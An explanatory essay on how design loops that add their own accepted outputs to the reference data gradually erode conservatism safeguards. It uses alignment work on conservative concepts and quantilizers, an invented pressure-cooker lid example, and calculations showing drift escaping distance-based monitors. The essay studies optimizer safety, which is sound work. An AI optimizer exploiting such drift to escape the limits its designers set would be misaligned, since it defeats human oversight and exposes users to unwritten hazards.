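# Cumulative drift when accepted generated designs become new precedent

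## The design loop and what conservatism means in it

Cumulative drift in automated design is the gradual shift in a system's standard of what is normal as its own designs join the data that define that standard. It matters for products that can hurt people because "stay close to what has worked before" is one of the few safeguards that doesn't require a complete list of dangers. If "what has worked before" comes to include the system's own recent output, each new design can be close to its immediate predecessors while the series as a whole moves far from anything people have lived with. Organizations can drift in a similar way without any software, as NASA did before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

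An engineer who hands a product to an optimizer, a program that searches for the design with the best score, has to write down what the product must and must not do. The list always leaves something out. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the rest to extreme values, and one of those may be something people care about. The agenda gives the example of a system that is given 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects as examples. It might produce an extremely tiny screwdriver, since tiny ones can be cheaper and the simplest description of a screwdriver may not exclude them. If a neglected variable affects someone's safety, the result is an *unwritten hazard*, a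 way a design can harm people that no written constraint or test covers.

One response is to tell the system to stay near designs that people already live with safely. Ordinary kitchen pots embody much unwritten knowledge about burns and cracked metal, and a new pot similar to them probably inherits most of it.

### Conservative concepts

The AI alignment literature has a worked-out version of this idea. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work, poses the problem of drawing a boundary around known good cases that is simple and also admits as few cases as possible. Suppose somebody says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits and is simple, but it lets in −1 and 9 to the power 999, which have little in common with the examples except oddness. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is nearly as simple and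 much narrower. "Primes between 3 and 19" is narrower again, at the price of a slightly more complicated rule. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" is the narrowest of all and useless, because no new number can ever qualify. (Taylor et al. make the same point about screwdrivers: a system with a perfectly minimal concept may report that it cannot make any, since it cannot copy its 10,000 examples exactly.)

The entry then applies this to an AI system that has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after being shown five burritos and five other things. The simplest rule that separates the two sets has no clause about poison unless one of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples may not make the rule exclude ricin, and adding one with ricin may not make it exclude radioactive iodine-131. A narrow rule around the five good burritos might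 exclude all three without anyone having to list them, since none of the five contained any.

That hope is fairly vague. Taylor et al. concede that it is unclear what counts as a reasonable conservative concept, or whether the intuition picks out a single natural kind of concept. It is also unclear which features a new design should share with earlier ones. Arbital notes that the boundary has to enclose burritos rather than images of burritos, because two burritos can look identical to a camera even if only one is poisoned. A manufacturer has a similar problem if its database leaves out relevant features, since a new pan may match the old ones in every recorded dimension but be made of a different alloy.

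Proponents of the approach openly accept that it may reject some good designs. In the sandwich example in MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the system may wrongly refuse some good sandwiches in exchange for never letting a toxic one through.

Powerful search raises a more serious concern. A simple, narrow concept can still contain a few dangerous instances, and Arbital warns that enough optimization for the highest score inside the boundary may find them. A burrito picked at random from inside the boundary is probably fine, but the cheapest one may not be, because searching for the lowest price favors unusual burritos. The entry suggests two remedies, though it presents neither as a solution. One is to refer unusual steps to a person, which brings back the ordinary weaknesses of human checking. The other is to treat a candidate as exceptional if it is the only one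 inside the boundary with the special property that the search was meant to find.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2016), commenting on Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, doubted that conservatism deserved separate work. If some process can determine, given enough time, whether a thing is a proper burrito, then training a system against that judge already rewards it for learning what "definitely a burrito" means and producing those. If no such judge exists, and people can only hope that the system extends the concept as intended, he felt hopeless about the whole enterprise. The reply on the page was that generalizing cautiously from sample burritos looked much simpler than building a judge that can recognize every poison. Christiano may be right about ideal judges, but for consumer products the available judge is often a test that takes hours or days, while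 harm may take years to appear, so conservatism is still needed.

### Nearness to a reference distribution

Engineers who design with machine learning use a statistical form of the same rule. A *precedent* is any design in the current data pool. The system compares new proposals with the precedents to judge whether they are normal or unusual. The *original precedents* are the human-made designs that were in the pool at the start. The *reference distribution* is a probability distribution, fitted to the current precedents, that measures how typical a design is. *Conservatism* is the rule that proposals must stay close to the reference distribution or be probable under it.

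The rule can take the form of a penalty. Yao, Gee and Bastani (2025), in *Diversity By Design*, choose a distribution *q* of generated designs to maximize

expected predicted score under *q* − (β/τ) · KL(*q* ‖ *p*),

where *p* is a reference distribution estimated from existing designs and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another that equals zero when they are identical. Setting β to zero removes the penalty, and a very large β forces the generated designs to match *p*. The setting τ tilts *p* itself toward high-scoring designs, so a reference distribution can lean toward performance before any loop has begun. Yao and colleagues add a hard limit as well, using a learned score for how much a design looks like the real ones.

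The rule can also be a plain distance. Fath Lipaei, Ghaemi and Sabzikari (2025), in *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design*, trained a fast predictor on part of a database of 150,000 simulated wing cases, then barred the search from any wing farther than a preset threshold from its twenty nearest neighbours in the training data. Out of 16,384 candidate shapes, 2,998 met every constraint. The team chose twenty of the best and simulated each at three speeds, and all sixty runs stayed within the hard limits. The same simulator had produced the training data, so this is good evidence that the predictor remained accurate inside the boundary. The simulator does not model structural or aeroelastic failure, so the runs did not test for either.

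Conservatism in this literature guards against errors in predicting a measured quantity, such as drag, which is a different motive from the burrito one. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that a predictor becomes unreliable far from its training data, where the best designs may well lie. Fath Lipaei and colleagues add that an optimizer moves toward the regions where prediction errors make designs look better than they are. Any protection this conservatism gives against unwritten hazards is a by-product.

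### One search or many rounds

The glider study is a one-off search: the data stay fixed, the optimizer runs, and the final designs are evaluated. Yao and colleagues state explicitly that the final scores are not used to update the system's model of the design space. A *design loop*, by contrast, is a repeated cycle in which a model proposes designs, a test accepts some, and the accepted ones join the data for the next model. One pass, called a *round*, goes as follows.

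1. The round begins with a data pool. In the first round it holds only the original precedents.
2. The system fits its models to the pool, usually a predictor of performance and often a generator of new candidates.
3. From the same pool it derives the reference distribution, which fixes what "normal" means for this round.
4. It searches for designs that score well and that conservatism admits.
5. The best candidates go to the *acceptance test*, which is whatever decides that a design enters the pool: a simulation, a learned predictor, a laboratory measurement or a human reviewer.
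6. The accepted designs enter the pool, and the next round starts from there.

Loops like this are common in drug and materials research. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (Fackeldey and Schütte, 2026) reduces the drug-discovery version to four operations: propose, score, select and adapt. *ALF* (2026), a software framework for scientific discovery, also has four: fit, score, evaluate and augment. Neither list has a separate step for conservatism, so a designer has to add one.

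Methods differ more in which designs they keep in the pool than in the names they use. In Fackeldey and Schütte's scheme, the pool has a fixed size and keeps only the best designs, old and new combined, so the original precedents can all disappear. *GENIAL* (Bouvier, Amaudruz and colleagues, 2025), which describes a search for low-power multiplier circuits at Huawei, adds every design it evaluates, good or bad. *Oracle-Budgeted Protein Design with Stochastic Search and Iterative Imitation* (2026) also keeps every sequence it has scored, but restarts each round's search from the best one found so far. *Steering an Active Learning Workflow Towards Novel Materials Discovery via Queue Prioritization* (2025) describes a generator that developers can retrain on its own earlier high-scoring outputs, with the stated aim of increasing the share of later outputs that score high.

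Practitioners have good reason to refit, because the loop adds measurements near the designs of interest. Any search against fixed data has to stay near the data for the predictor to be reliable, but has to move away from them to find improvements. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) describe this trade-off in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*. They ease it by reweighting the existing data toward the region the search has reached, but reweighting adds no new measurements.

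Retraining on generated designs can bring large gains. In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025) started from 10,206 known molecules and looked for denser ones with a higher heat of formation. Four times, they ran quantum-chemical simulations on a batch of generated molecules and retrained their predictors on all the results. Retraining cut the prediction error on generated molecules by a factor of up to 19 and raised the predictor's precision in picking out top performers from 7% to 86%. The best molecule from the loop reached a combined score of 5.24, compared with 4.80 for the best in the original data and 3.56 and 4.48 for two generators without retraining. Bouvier and colleagues also report that their growing dataset raises the accuracy their predictor can attain and gives it more varied designs to learn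 from.

These are reasons to refit the *predictor*. Antoniuk and colleagues' model got better at predicting density because someone had simulated density, and adding new molecules would not have improved its predictions of a property that nobody had computed. An engineer doesn't have to refit the reference distribution at the same time. But if both are fitted to the same pool, as in the steps above, refitting one also changes the other, and the boundary of what counts as normal moves with the search. *Drift* is the distance between the current reference distribution and the one fitted to the original precedents. It is zero in a one-off search because the reference distribution is never refitted.

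### An invented example: pressure-cooker lids

The rest of the argument uses an invented product with invented numbers. A manufacturer of pressure cookers has a pool of human-designed lids with a mean thickness of 4.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.25 mm. The search favours thin lids because its objective is low weight. A written static-strength rule permits any lid thicker than 2.0 mm. Conservatism here means admitting a lid only if its thickness is within 0.5 mm of the pool's centre, which is the average thickness of the lids in the pool at the time. The unwritten hazard is that lids of 2.5 mm or less crack after years of use. Nobody at the company knows this, and none of its tests runs long enough to reveal it.

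Without conservatism, the search would settle just above 2.0 mm, and the lid would pass the strength rule but crack some years later on a stove. With conservatism and a pool that never changes, the thinnest admissible lid is 3.5 mm, a millimetre above the 2.5 mm hazard threshold. If the original thicknesses follow a normal distribution, 2.5 mm is six standard deviations below their mean, and only about one original lid in a billion would be that thin. The drawback is that the manufacturer can't sell a 3.0 mm lid that would have been lighter and safe, and the rule would reject about one in twenty of the original lids. But the cook is protected from a danger that nobody at the company has heard of, which is the aim of the burrito proposal.

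Now suppose the manufacturer repeats the search, adding accepted lids to the pool of precedents after each round. The 3.5 mm lids pass the strength rule, join the pool and pull its average below 4.0 mm, at a rate that depends on how many join and how many old ones remain. The band of admissible thicknesses moves down with the average. A 3.4 mm lid, too thin in the first round, may be admissible a round or two later and then join the pool as well. The search never proposes a lid more than half a millimetre from the centre of its current precedents, but the rule may no longer protect the cook as that centre moves.

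## How adding accepted designs moves the boundary of what counts as normal

How fast the centre moves depends mostly on what the manufacturer does with its old lids. In the easiest case to calculate, the pool starts with *n* original designs, and the rule accepts any design within a fixed distance *r* of the pool's average. The search always proposes the acceptable design that lies furthest in the direction the objective favours, which is exactly *r* from the average. Each proposal joins the pool, and the system then recomputes the average. Because the rule depends only on the average, drift is the distance *D* between the current average and the original one, measured in units of *r*.

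The pressure-cooker lid example uses *n* = 100, with *r* = 0.5 mm and a starting average of 4.0 mm as before. A lid at the 2.5 mm hazard threshold becomes admissible once the average falls to 3.0 mm, a drift of two radii. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) proves the growth rates derived below for self-updating anomaly detectors facing a worst-case opponent.

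### Three rules for old designs

Suppose the manufacturer keeps everything. The *k*th accepted lid is one radius thinner than the current average and is one lid among *n* + *k*, so it lowers the average by 1/(*n* + *k*) of a radius. After *i* additions the total is

*D* = 1/(*n* + 1) + 1/(*n* + 2) + … + 1/(*n* + *i*) ≤ ln(1 + *i*/*n*).

Each term 1/(*n* + *k*) is smaller than the area under the curve 1/*x* between *n* + *k* − 1 and *n* + *k*, and those areas add up to ln((*n* + *i*)/*n*), which gives the bound. Drift slows because each new lid is a smaller part of a bigger pool, but it never stops. The first radius of drift takes about 170 lids, the second about 470 more, and a third would take nearly 1,300 more. The 2.5 mm lid becomes admissible after about 640 additions.

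A pool of fixed size behaves differently. Each new lid pushes an old one out, and if the manufacturer removes lids at random, the one that leaves has on average the same thickness as the pool. The new lid is one radius thinner than that and always has a weight of 1/*n*, so in expectation

*D* = *i*/*n*.

This grows in a straight line. Two hundred additions are enough to admit the 2.5 mm lid.

Removing the oldest lid after each addition makes the drift faster still. The thick originals all leave first, and the 2.5 mm lid becomes admissible after 117 additions. Later, the average thickness falls by two radii per hundred additions, because the newest lid is one radius thinner than the average and the average lid is about fifty additions old. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), a paper on searching for neural-network designs, uses this removal rule and compares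 it with one that discards the worst design. The worst lid is the thickest, so discarding it would produce drift at least as fast.

A third possibility is to keep the pool at a fixed size, with random removal, but let the search supply only a share *v* of the additions. The rest are fresh draws from the original source, here newly commissioned human-designed lids. A generated lid lowers the average by 1/*n* of a radius, as before. A fresh lid is on average *D* radii thicker than the current pool, so it raises the average by *D*/*n*. The expected change in *D* per addition is therefore

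[*v* − (1 − *v*)*D*]/*n*.

The downward push is constant, while the pull back grows with the distance already covered. They balance at *D* = *v*/(1 − *v*), and a pool that starts at zero approaches this value without ever exceeding it in expectation:

expected *D* = [*v*/(1 − *v*)] · [1 − (1 − (1 − *v*)/*n*)^*i*].

If one addition in ten is generated, the expected average never falls by more than about 0.06 mm. If half are, the limit is one radius, or 0.5 mm. A drift of two radii requires a generated share of at least two thirds, and at exactly two thirds the expected average approaches 3.0 mm without reaching it. A small share of fresh lids does little to slow the drift. With 90% generated, the 2.5 mm lid becomes admissible after about 250 additions, only about fifty later than with no fresh lids.

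The thinnest admissible lid starts at 3.50 mm under all three rules. It then changes as follows, in millimetres, where 2.00 is the limit set by the written strength rule.

| Lids added | Keep everything | Fixed size | Fixed size, half the additions fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.30 | 3.25 | 3.39 |
| 100 | 3.15 | 3.00 | 3.30 |
| 200 | 2.95 | 2.50 | 3.18 |
| 640 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.02 |

The last column gives expected values. In a pool of 100 where half the additions are fresh, chance would typically move the average by less than a tenth of a millimetre either way. The average would vary more in a smaller pool.

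### Selection makes the steps add up

Retraining a model on its own output doesn't by itself push it in any particular direction. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that, with unlimited data, a language model trained only on unselected samples of its own text doesn't change. With limited data, it drifts, but in no consistent direction. *Context Collapse* (2026) proves that in linear regression, the error grows without limit if each model trains only on the latest generated data, but stays bounded if each trains on all the data collected so far.

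Keeping every design in the pool limits drift from random errors, but it only slows drift from steady selection. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also cites a proof that accumulating data prevents collapse, the progressive loss of variety in such loops. That proof and the second result concern random errors, which partly cancel. In a pool that keeps everything, an error at step *k* has a size of about 1/(*n* + *k*), and the squares of those sizes add up to a finite total. The lids all err in the same direction, so the sizes themselves add up, and that sum has no limit.

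Keeping every accepted design in the pool also slows recovery. Hardt finds that when each model trains on a mixture of fresh data and the latest model's output, a fixed share of fresh data shrinks the gap to the original source geometrically, but only as a power of time if the pool retains everything. Suppose the lid manufacturer notices the problem at a drift of two radii and then adds only human-designed lids. In the fixed-size pool, 69 of them halve the drift. The pool that kept everything now holds about 740 lids and needs about 740 more to halve its drift.

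The keep-everything rule can apply even when each model trains on a fixed number of designs. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* describes a common arrangement in which developers draw a fixed-size subset from the accumulated pool. If they draw it at random, its average follows the whole pool's average, so drift is logarithmic. The fixed-size formula applies only when old designs are removed from the pool.

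Published design loops vary widely in how much they add. *Navigating Sparse Singlet Fission Chemical Space* (2026), a search for molecules with a rare response to light, added 4,665 generated molecules to its training set after the first round and then repeated the process. *Pathway-Guided Optimization of Deep Generative Molecular Design Models for Cancer Therapy* (2024) added far fewer, at 50 optimized molecules per round for ten rounds. After the first retraining, its pool consists of a tenth of the 228,497 original molecules plus every optimized molecule from earlier rounds. If each molecule counted equally, the logarithmic bound would limit drift to about 0.02 radii, but the retraining weights molecules by score, which gives the few new ones more influence.

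*Steering topology distributions for unified generative design of architected metamaterials* (2026) describes a method closer to full replacement. Each round fine-tunes a generator of material structures on the best of its own current output, which, according to the paper, gradually shifts the distribution toward what the task rewards. A lid manufacturer that replaced its whole pool every round would lower the average by a full radius each time, and the 2.5 mm lid would be admissible in the third round. The metamaterials generator, however, starts from broad pretraining, and the paper argues that it retains access to that knowledge.

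The formulas describe an average, and a trained generator can move further than the average of its data. *From Memorization to Creativity* (2026) uses a language model to propose neural networks for image recognition and adds the selected ones to the model's training set. That set grew from 1,698 to 1,911 examples between cycles 1 and 15, which would limit a moving average to 0.12 radii. Over those cycles, the proportion of valid proposals that reached 40% accuracy after one pass of training rose from 2% to 81%. Repeated fine-tuning probably explains much of the difference, since each cycle can build on shifts already in the model. The logarithmic bound is therefore not a reliable limit on drift when the reference distribution is a generator of this kind.

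### What the calculation assumes

The rates describe a worst case, in which someone always chooses the admissible design that pulls the average furthest. An optimizer that pursues only its score makes the same choice even if no one intends to move the average, because the thinnest admissible lid also scores best. This depends on the objective. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, argues that Stuart Russell's warning that optimizers push neglected variables to extremes is not obviously true in general. The post finds this likely when optimization drives the target variables to unusual values, and less clear when they only have to reach plausible ones. A manufacturer that asked for a lid of some ordinary weight, rather than the lightest possible, might see little drift.

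A weaker search also slows the drift. If accepted designs lie on average a fraction *f* of a radius along the favoured direction, all three expressions for *D* are multiplied by *f*. If *f* is one half, the 2.5 mm lid becomes admissible after 400 additions in the fixed-size pool and about 5,400 in the pool that keeps everything. If the objective changes direction between rounds, some of the steps cancel.

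The calculation also recomputes the average after every lid, whereas most loops add a batch per round. Batching does not change the expected drift in the fixed-size pool. But if the manufacturer keeps everything and adds twenty lids at a time, it needs 36 rounds, or 720 lids, rather than about 640.

A mixed pool holds its reference in place only if fresh lids can enter without passing the closeness test, and this is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Suppose half the additions are fresh but must pass the test. As the average approaches 3.5 mm, the test rejects nearly half of the fresh lids for being too thick, and those it admits are thinner than typical originals. The generated share of what enters the pool rises to about two thirds, so the limit moves from one radius to two or more. At that distance, the test would reject almost every fresh lid.

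### Re-estimating the radius

A system may also recompute the radius from the pool, for example by admitting any lid within two standard deviations of the average. This rule initially matches the previous one, because two standard deviations of the original lids are 0.5 mm. Adding a lid more than about one standard deviation from the average then widens the pool's spread, and adding a closer one narrows it.

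A search that works at the edge of the ball adds lids two standard deviations from the average, which increases the spread. Each lid lowers the average and lets the next one be farther from it. If the manufacturer keeps everything, the 2.5 mm lid becomes acceptable after about 70 additions rather than 640. Re-estimating the radius here removes most of the protection that a large pool gave, although it may look like routine statistical maintenance.

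Narrowing has the opposite effect. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *SN-EDA*, analyse a search that draws designs from a bell curve, keeps the best 35% and fits the next curve only to those. When the objective is a steady slope, each round moves the average by about 1.06 standard deviations but leaves only 29% of the variance, so the next step is little more than half as long. The steps add up to at most 2.28 of the original standard deviations. For the lids, that is 0.57 mm, so the average would stop near 3.43 mm, far above the hazard. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) explains that, in general, the distance moved equals the strength of selection multiplied by the variance, and strong selection reduces the variance.

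This protection is fragile because engineers treat the narrowing as a defect, which they call premature convergence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that multiplying the variance by at least 3.47 every round keeps the search moving indefinitely. Their method instead skews the sampling in the direction of recent progress, which extends the total distance the search moves to 4.12 standard deviations. The lids would then average about 2.97 mm.

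Whether the measured spread of accepted designs grows or shrinks can depend on the point it is measured from. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, draws 150 random designs, keeps the best 50 and calculates their spread twice. The spread along the favoured direction is smaller than before when measured around the 50 designs' own average, but larger when measured around the previous average, because it then includes the shift between the two averages. Hansen recommends the second measure for a search that has to keep moving. In a conservatism rule, that measure would permit a longer departure after each successful one.

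Some feedback loops deliberately widen the range of designs a generator can produce. *Active Flow Expansion for Out-of-Distribution Discovery* (2026) trains a generator on its own verified outputs so that this range grows with each round. It targets designs at the edge of the range because ordinary sampling mostly produces designs from the dense middle.

### Why drift is hard to notice

In the fixed-size pool, each accepted lid lowers the average by 0.005 mm. Each lid is exactly one radius from the average when it enters, so an alarm that measures distance from the current average never sounds. Engineers who monitor machinery have a similar problem with baselines that update themselves. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) proposes a moving average that leaves out the latest readings, to avoid masking real faults. A design loop could likewise judge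 each new lid against the average from *L* additions earlier. In the fixed-size pool, this slows the long-run drift from 1/*n* to 1/(*n* + *L*) radii per addition, but the drift still has no limit.

Whether a design looks new depends on the collection it is compared with. *QSAR-Guided Generative Framework for the Discovery of Synthetically Viable Odorants* (2025) compared 18,992 generated scent molecules with the predictor's training data and with two outside catalogues of known molecules. About a quarter were close enough to the training data to count as familiar but had no close match in either catalogue. Familiarity also did not indicate safety, since 81% of the chemically reactive molecules the study identified were inside the familiar region.

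Comparing new designs with the originals avoids the moving baseline, but it works less well as the number of recorded features grows. Suppose the database holds 200 independent features per lid, and an inspector scores each lid by its squared distance from the original average, with each feature measured in standard deviations. A typical original scores about 200, give or take 20. An otherwise ordinary 3.0 mm lid is four standard deviations too thin, which adds 16 to its score where an ordinary thickness would add about 1. It therefore scores about 215, and roughly one original lid in five scores higher. Even a 2.5 mm lid, which is so thin that only one original in a billion would be as extreme on thickness alone, scores only about 235, and one original in twenty scores higher.

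Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015), in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams*, prove a general version of this for normally distributed data. When a monitor tracks how probable the data are, its signal-to-noise ratio for a change of fixed size falls at least as fast as 1/*d* as the number of dimensions *d* grows. In their experiments, this loss could already impair detection at about ten dimensions. The result doesn't cover changes that grow with *d*, so a drift that showed up in every added feature could become easier to detect.

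The same arithmetic weakens the closeness rule. With 200 features, a typical original lies about 14 standard deviations from the average, so a ball needs a radius at least that large to admit ordinary designs. A search can then use that whole distance to change thickness alone, by 14 standard deviations, or 3.5 mm. Even in the first round, only the written strength rule would stop the lid from getting thinner.

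Checking each feature separately would reveal the thin lids, but it would also create false alarms. With 200 features and a 5% error rate per check, about ten would look suspicious even if the pool had not changed. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of drift detection, advises against feature-by-feature detectors for high-dimensional data when false alarms are a serious problem. In its experiments, two detectors that examine all the features together also became worse at detecting drift as the number of dimensions grew. An inspector who already knew that thickness mattered could plot it alone.

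## Why many cautious rounds add up to one strong search

The average thickness of a pool of designs leaves out most of the information in a reference distribution. Many design loops use a generator, a model that has learned a probability distribution over whole designs and can draw new ones from it. Each round, developers retrain the generator on the designs that passed selection. The KL divergence, in nats, measures how far the generator's distribution drifts. It can stay small from each round to the next even as the loop gradually reaches the distribution that a single aggressive search would have produced.

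Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved the basic result for such loops in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Most of the later theory in this section builds on their model.

### Training only on selected outputs

The motivating example is an image service such as Midjourney, which returns four images for each prompt and lets the user pick one to enlarge. The enlarged images end up in a public dataset, and somebody may train the next generator on it. The model of one round has three steps.

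1. The current generator, with density *p*ₜ, produces *K* candidates independently.
2. A selector picks one of them. Candidate *x*ₖ wins with probability e^*r*(*x*ₖ) / [e^*r*(*x*₁) + … + e^*r*(*x*_K)], where *r* is a reward that expresses what the selector likes.
3. The developer trains the next generator, *p*ₜ₊₁, on the winners alone.

The selector often picks the worse candidate, because a candidate with one more unit of reward than its rival is only about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

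If the new generator reproduces the distribution of winners exactly, it multiplies the old density at each design by a factor that depends on how the design compares with typical candidates. This factor is at most *K*, because even a design that beats every other is at most *K* times as likely to appear among *K* candidates as in a single draw. Choosing among four candidates can therefore at most quadruple a design's density in one round. These factors multiply across rounds, so ten such rounds can raise the density by a factor of up to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

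As *K* grows, the update approaches a simple formula:

*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) · e^*r*(*x*) / *Z*ₜ,

where *Z*ₜ is the average of e^*r* under *p*ₜ and makes the probabilities add up to one. Each round multiplies the density by e^*r*, so after *t* rounds

*p*ₜ(*x*) ∝ *p*₀(*x*) · e^(*t*·*r*(*x*)).

Ferbach and colleagues point out that this is also the solution to a familiar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of tuning chatbots to human ratings, a developer looks for the distribution *q* that maximizes

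expected *r* under *q* − β · KL(*q* ‖ *p*₀).

The solution is proportional to *p*₀ · e^(*r*/β). Setting β to 1/*t* gives the formula for the loop, so *t* rounds of selection give the same result as one optimization with a penalty of 1/*t*. Ten mild rounds, for example, are equivalent to one search in which the penalty for leaving the original distribution is a tenth of its value for a single round.

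The same algebra applies when conservatism takes the form of a penalty. Suppose that in every round a manufacturer penalizes divergence from the latest reference distribution with strength β. Each round then multiplies the density by e^(*r*/β), so *t* rounds produce the same result as a single search with a penalty of strength β/*t*. Relative to the original precedents, the penalty gets weaker every round even though β stays the same.

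For any *K* of at least two, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of e^*r* rises each round by at least (*K* − 1)/*K* times the variance of e^*r* divided by its maximum. Selection can raise the expected value only while designs still differ in reward. Because the reward has a maximum, the total rise is finite, so the variance must shrink to zero. If the first generator gives positive probability to the set of best-scoring designs, the loop converges to that generator's distribution restricted to that set.

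So the loop ends in the best region that the *first* model could reach. With exact refitting, it never produces a design that the first model gave zero probability, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Designs inside the best region also keep their original relative frequencies. If a lid's colour is unrelated to the reward, for example, it would stay as varied as it was while the thickness converged.

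Ferbach and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They started with a generator trained on its 50,000 training images. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 new images, the selection step kept 2,500, and the researchers retrained the generator on those. The reward came from an image classifier with 92.39% accuracy and was proportional to the probability that the image showed an airplane. Within ten rounds, the output had collapsed to airplanes.

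Because that run rewarded airplanes, it mainly shows how complete the collapse can be. A second run is more relevant to unwritten hazards. Its reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it had chosen, so no class had an explicit advantage. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal over 20 rounds, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. (When the researchers mixed real images into each round, the proportions stayed roughly equal.) Three repetitions gave similar curves. The images did not get noticeably worse, and their score on a standard measure of individual image realism went up. Someone who inspected them one at a time would have found little to object to, although the collection as a whole had changed a great deal.

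### Twelve rounds of lids

Suppose the lid generator is the bell curve from the earlier example, with a mean of 4.0 mm and a standard deviation of 0.25 mm, and the reward rises by 2 for every millimetre of metal saved. Multiplying a normal curve by the exponential of a straight-line reward gives another normal curve with the same spread and a different mean. The mean moves by the slope times the variance, here 2 × 0.0625 = 0.125 mm, or half a standard deviation per round. (Unlike the search that Zhang and colleagues analysed, this softer kind of selection does not narrow the spread.)

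For two normal curves with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance *d* apart, the KL divergence is *d*²/(2σ²). The divergence is always 0.5²/2 = 0.125 nats between successive rounds, but it is (0.5*t*)²/2 = 0.125*t*² nats between round *t* and the original.

| Round | Mean (mm) | Divergence from previous round | Divergence from original | Lids at or below 2.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
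| 1 | 3.875 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1 in 53 million |
| 4 | 3.50 | 0.125 | 2 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 0.125 | 8 | 1 in 44 |
| 12 | 2.50 | 0.125 | 18 | 1 in 2 |

By round 12, half the lids are thin enough to crack after years of use. The twelve per-round figures add up to only 1.5 nats, a twelfth of the actual divergence.

Adding up the KL divergences from each round would suit random drift, but it badly understates the drift that steady selection causes, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. A walker who takes twelve one-metre steps in the same direction ends up 12 metres away. The square of that distance is 144, but the squares of the steps add up to only 12.

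A change of 0.125 nats is also hard to see. An inspector who compares one lid from each of two successive rounds and guesses that the thinner one is newer will be right about 64% of the time. If one lid is from round 12 and the other is an original, the same guess is practically always right.

One search with a penalty of β = 1 would have moved the mean only to 3.875 mm. Twelve rounds are equivalent to one search with β = 1/12, a setting that a cautious manufacturer might well have refused if an engineer had proposed it openly.

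The example departs from the convergence theorem in that its straight-line reward has no maximum, so the mean would keep falling for as long as the loop ran. The written strength rule sets a floor of 2.0 mm, which the table ignores, though it would remove about 2% of the lids in round 12. With that floor, the lids would eventually pile up just above 2.0 mm. The search would have settled there without any conservatism, so conservatism against a moving reference only delays the outcome.

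### Repeating a quantilizer

A *quantilizer* limits a search without penalties. It samples at random from the best-scoring fraction *q* of a trusted distribution instead of taking the single best option. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed it for objectives that leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a stock-trading system whose objective doesn't account for whether it causes a market crash.

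A quantilizer samples from the top fraction *q* of a trusted distribution. If a random draw from the whole distribution is catastrophic with probability at most *c*, a draw from the top fraction is catastrophic with probability at most *c*/*q*, because catastrophic options can make up at most *c* of its total probability *q*. If one design in a million is dangerous, sampling from the top tenth raises the risk to at most one in 100,000. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the danger is, which makes it attractive for unwritten hazards. However, it limits only the probability of a catastrophe. A comment on the blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that there is no such guarantee for expected harm if the hidden harm from an action has no upper bound.

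In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Abram Demski describes a scheme for building question-answering systems in which each round's systems supply the trusted distribution and the scoring rule for the next round. He objects to his own scheme on the grounds that quantilizing once limits risk, but repeating it seems to weaken that limit further each round until none is left.

In the simplest case, the ranking stays the same in every round. Each round samples from the top tenth of the trusted distribution, and the result becomes the trusted distribution for the next round. After two rounds, the remaining designs are the top hundredth of the original distribution, and after six, they are the top millionth. Six rounds are therefore equivalent to sampling once from the top millionth, and the guarantee becomes *c* divided by a millionth. If *c* is one in a million, the guarantee reaches 1.

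The same thing happens if the system draws ten candidates and keeps the best. A second-round winner has beaten nine rivals, each of which had already beaten nine others. After six rounds, the winner is the champion of a knockout tournament with a million entrants. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) shows that keeping the best of *n* candidates moves a distribution by a divergence of at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* nats. This bound is 1.4 nats for ten candidates, which adds up to 8.4 over six rounds, and 12.8 nats for a million candidates.

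Repetition also reduces the number of samples that strong selection needs. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that quantilizing takes many samples for a small advantage, because the number of samples grows as 1/*q* while the amount of optimization grows only as the logarithm of 1/*q*. Producing a thousand best-of-a-million lids directly would take a billion draws. A loop that trains each generator on a thousand winners needs 10,000 draws per round, or 60,000 over six rounds. No generator would reproduce the distribution of winners perfectly from a thousand examples, but a manufacturer who could never make a billion draws might run the loop without noticing that it had the same effect.

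Some engineers deliberately run this loop as an optimizer. Examples include the bell-curve search that Zhang and colleagues analysed and the standard method in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*. A design loop that refits its reference distribution to its best designs does much the same thing, even if its developers don't call it an optimizer.

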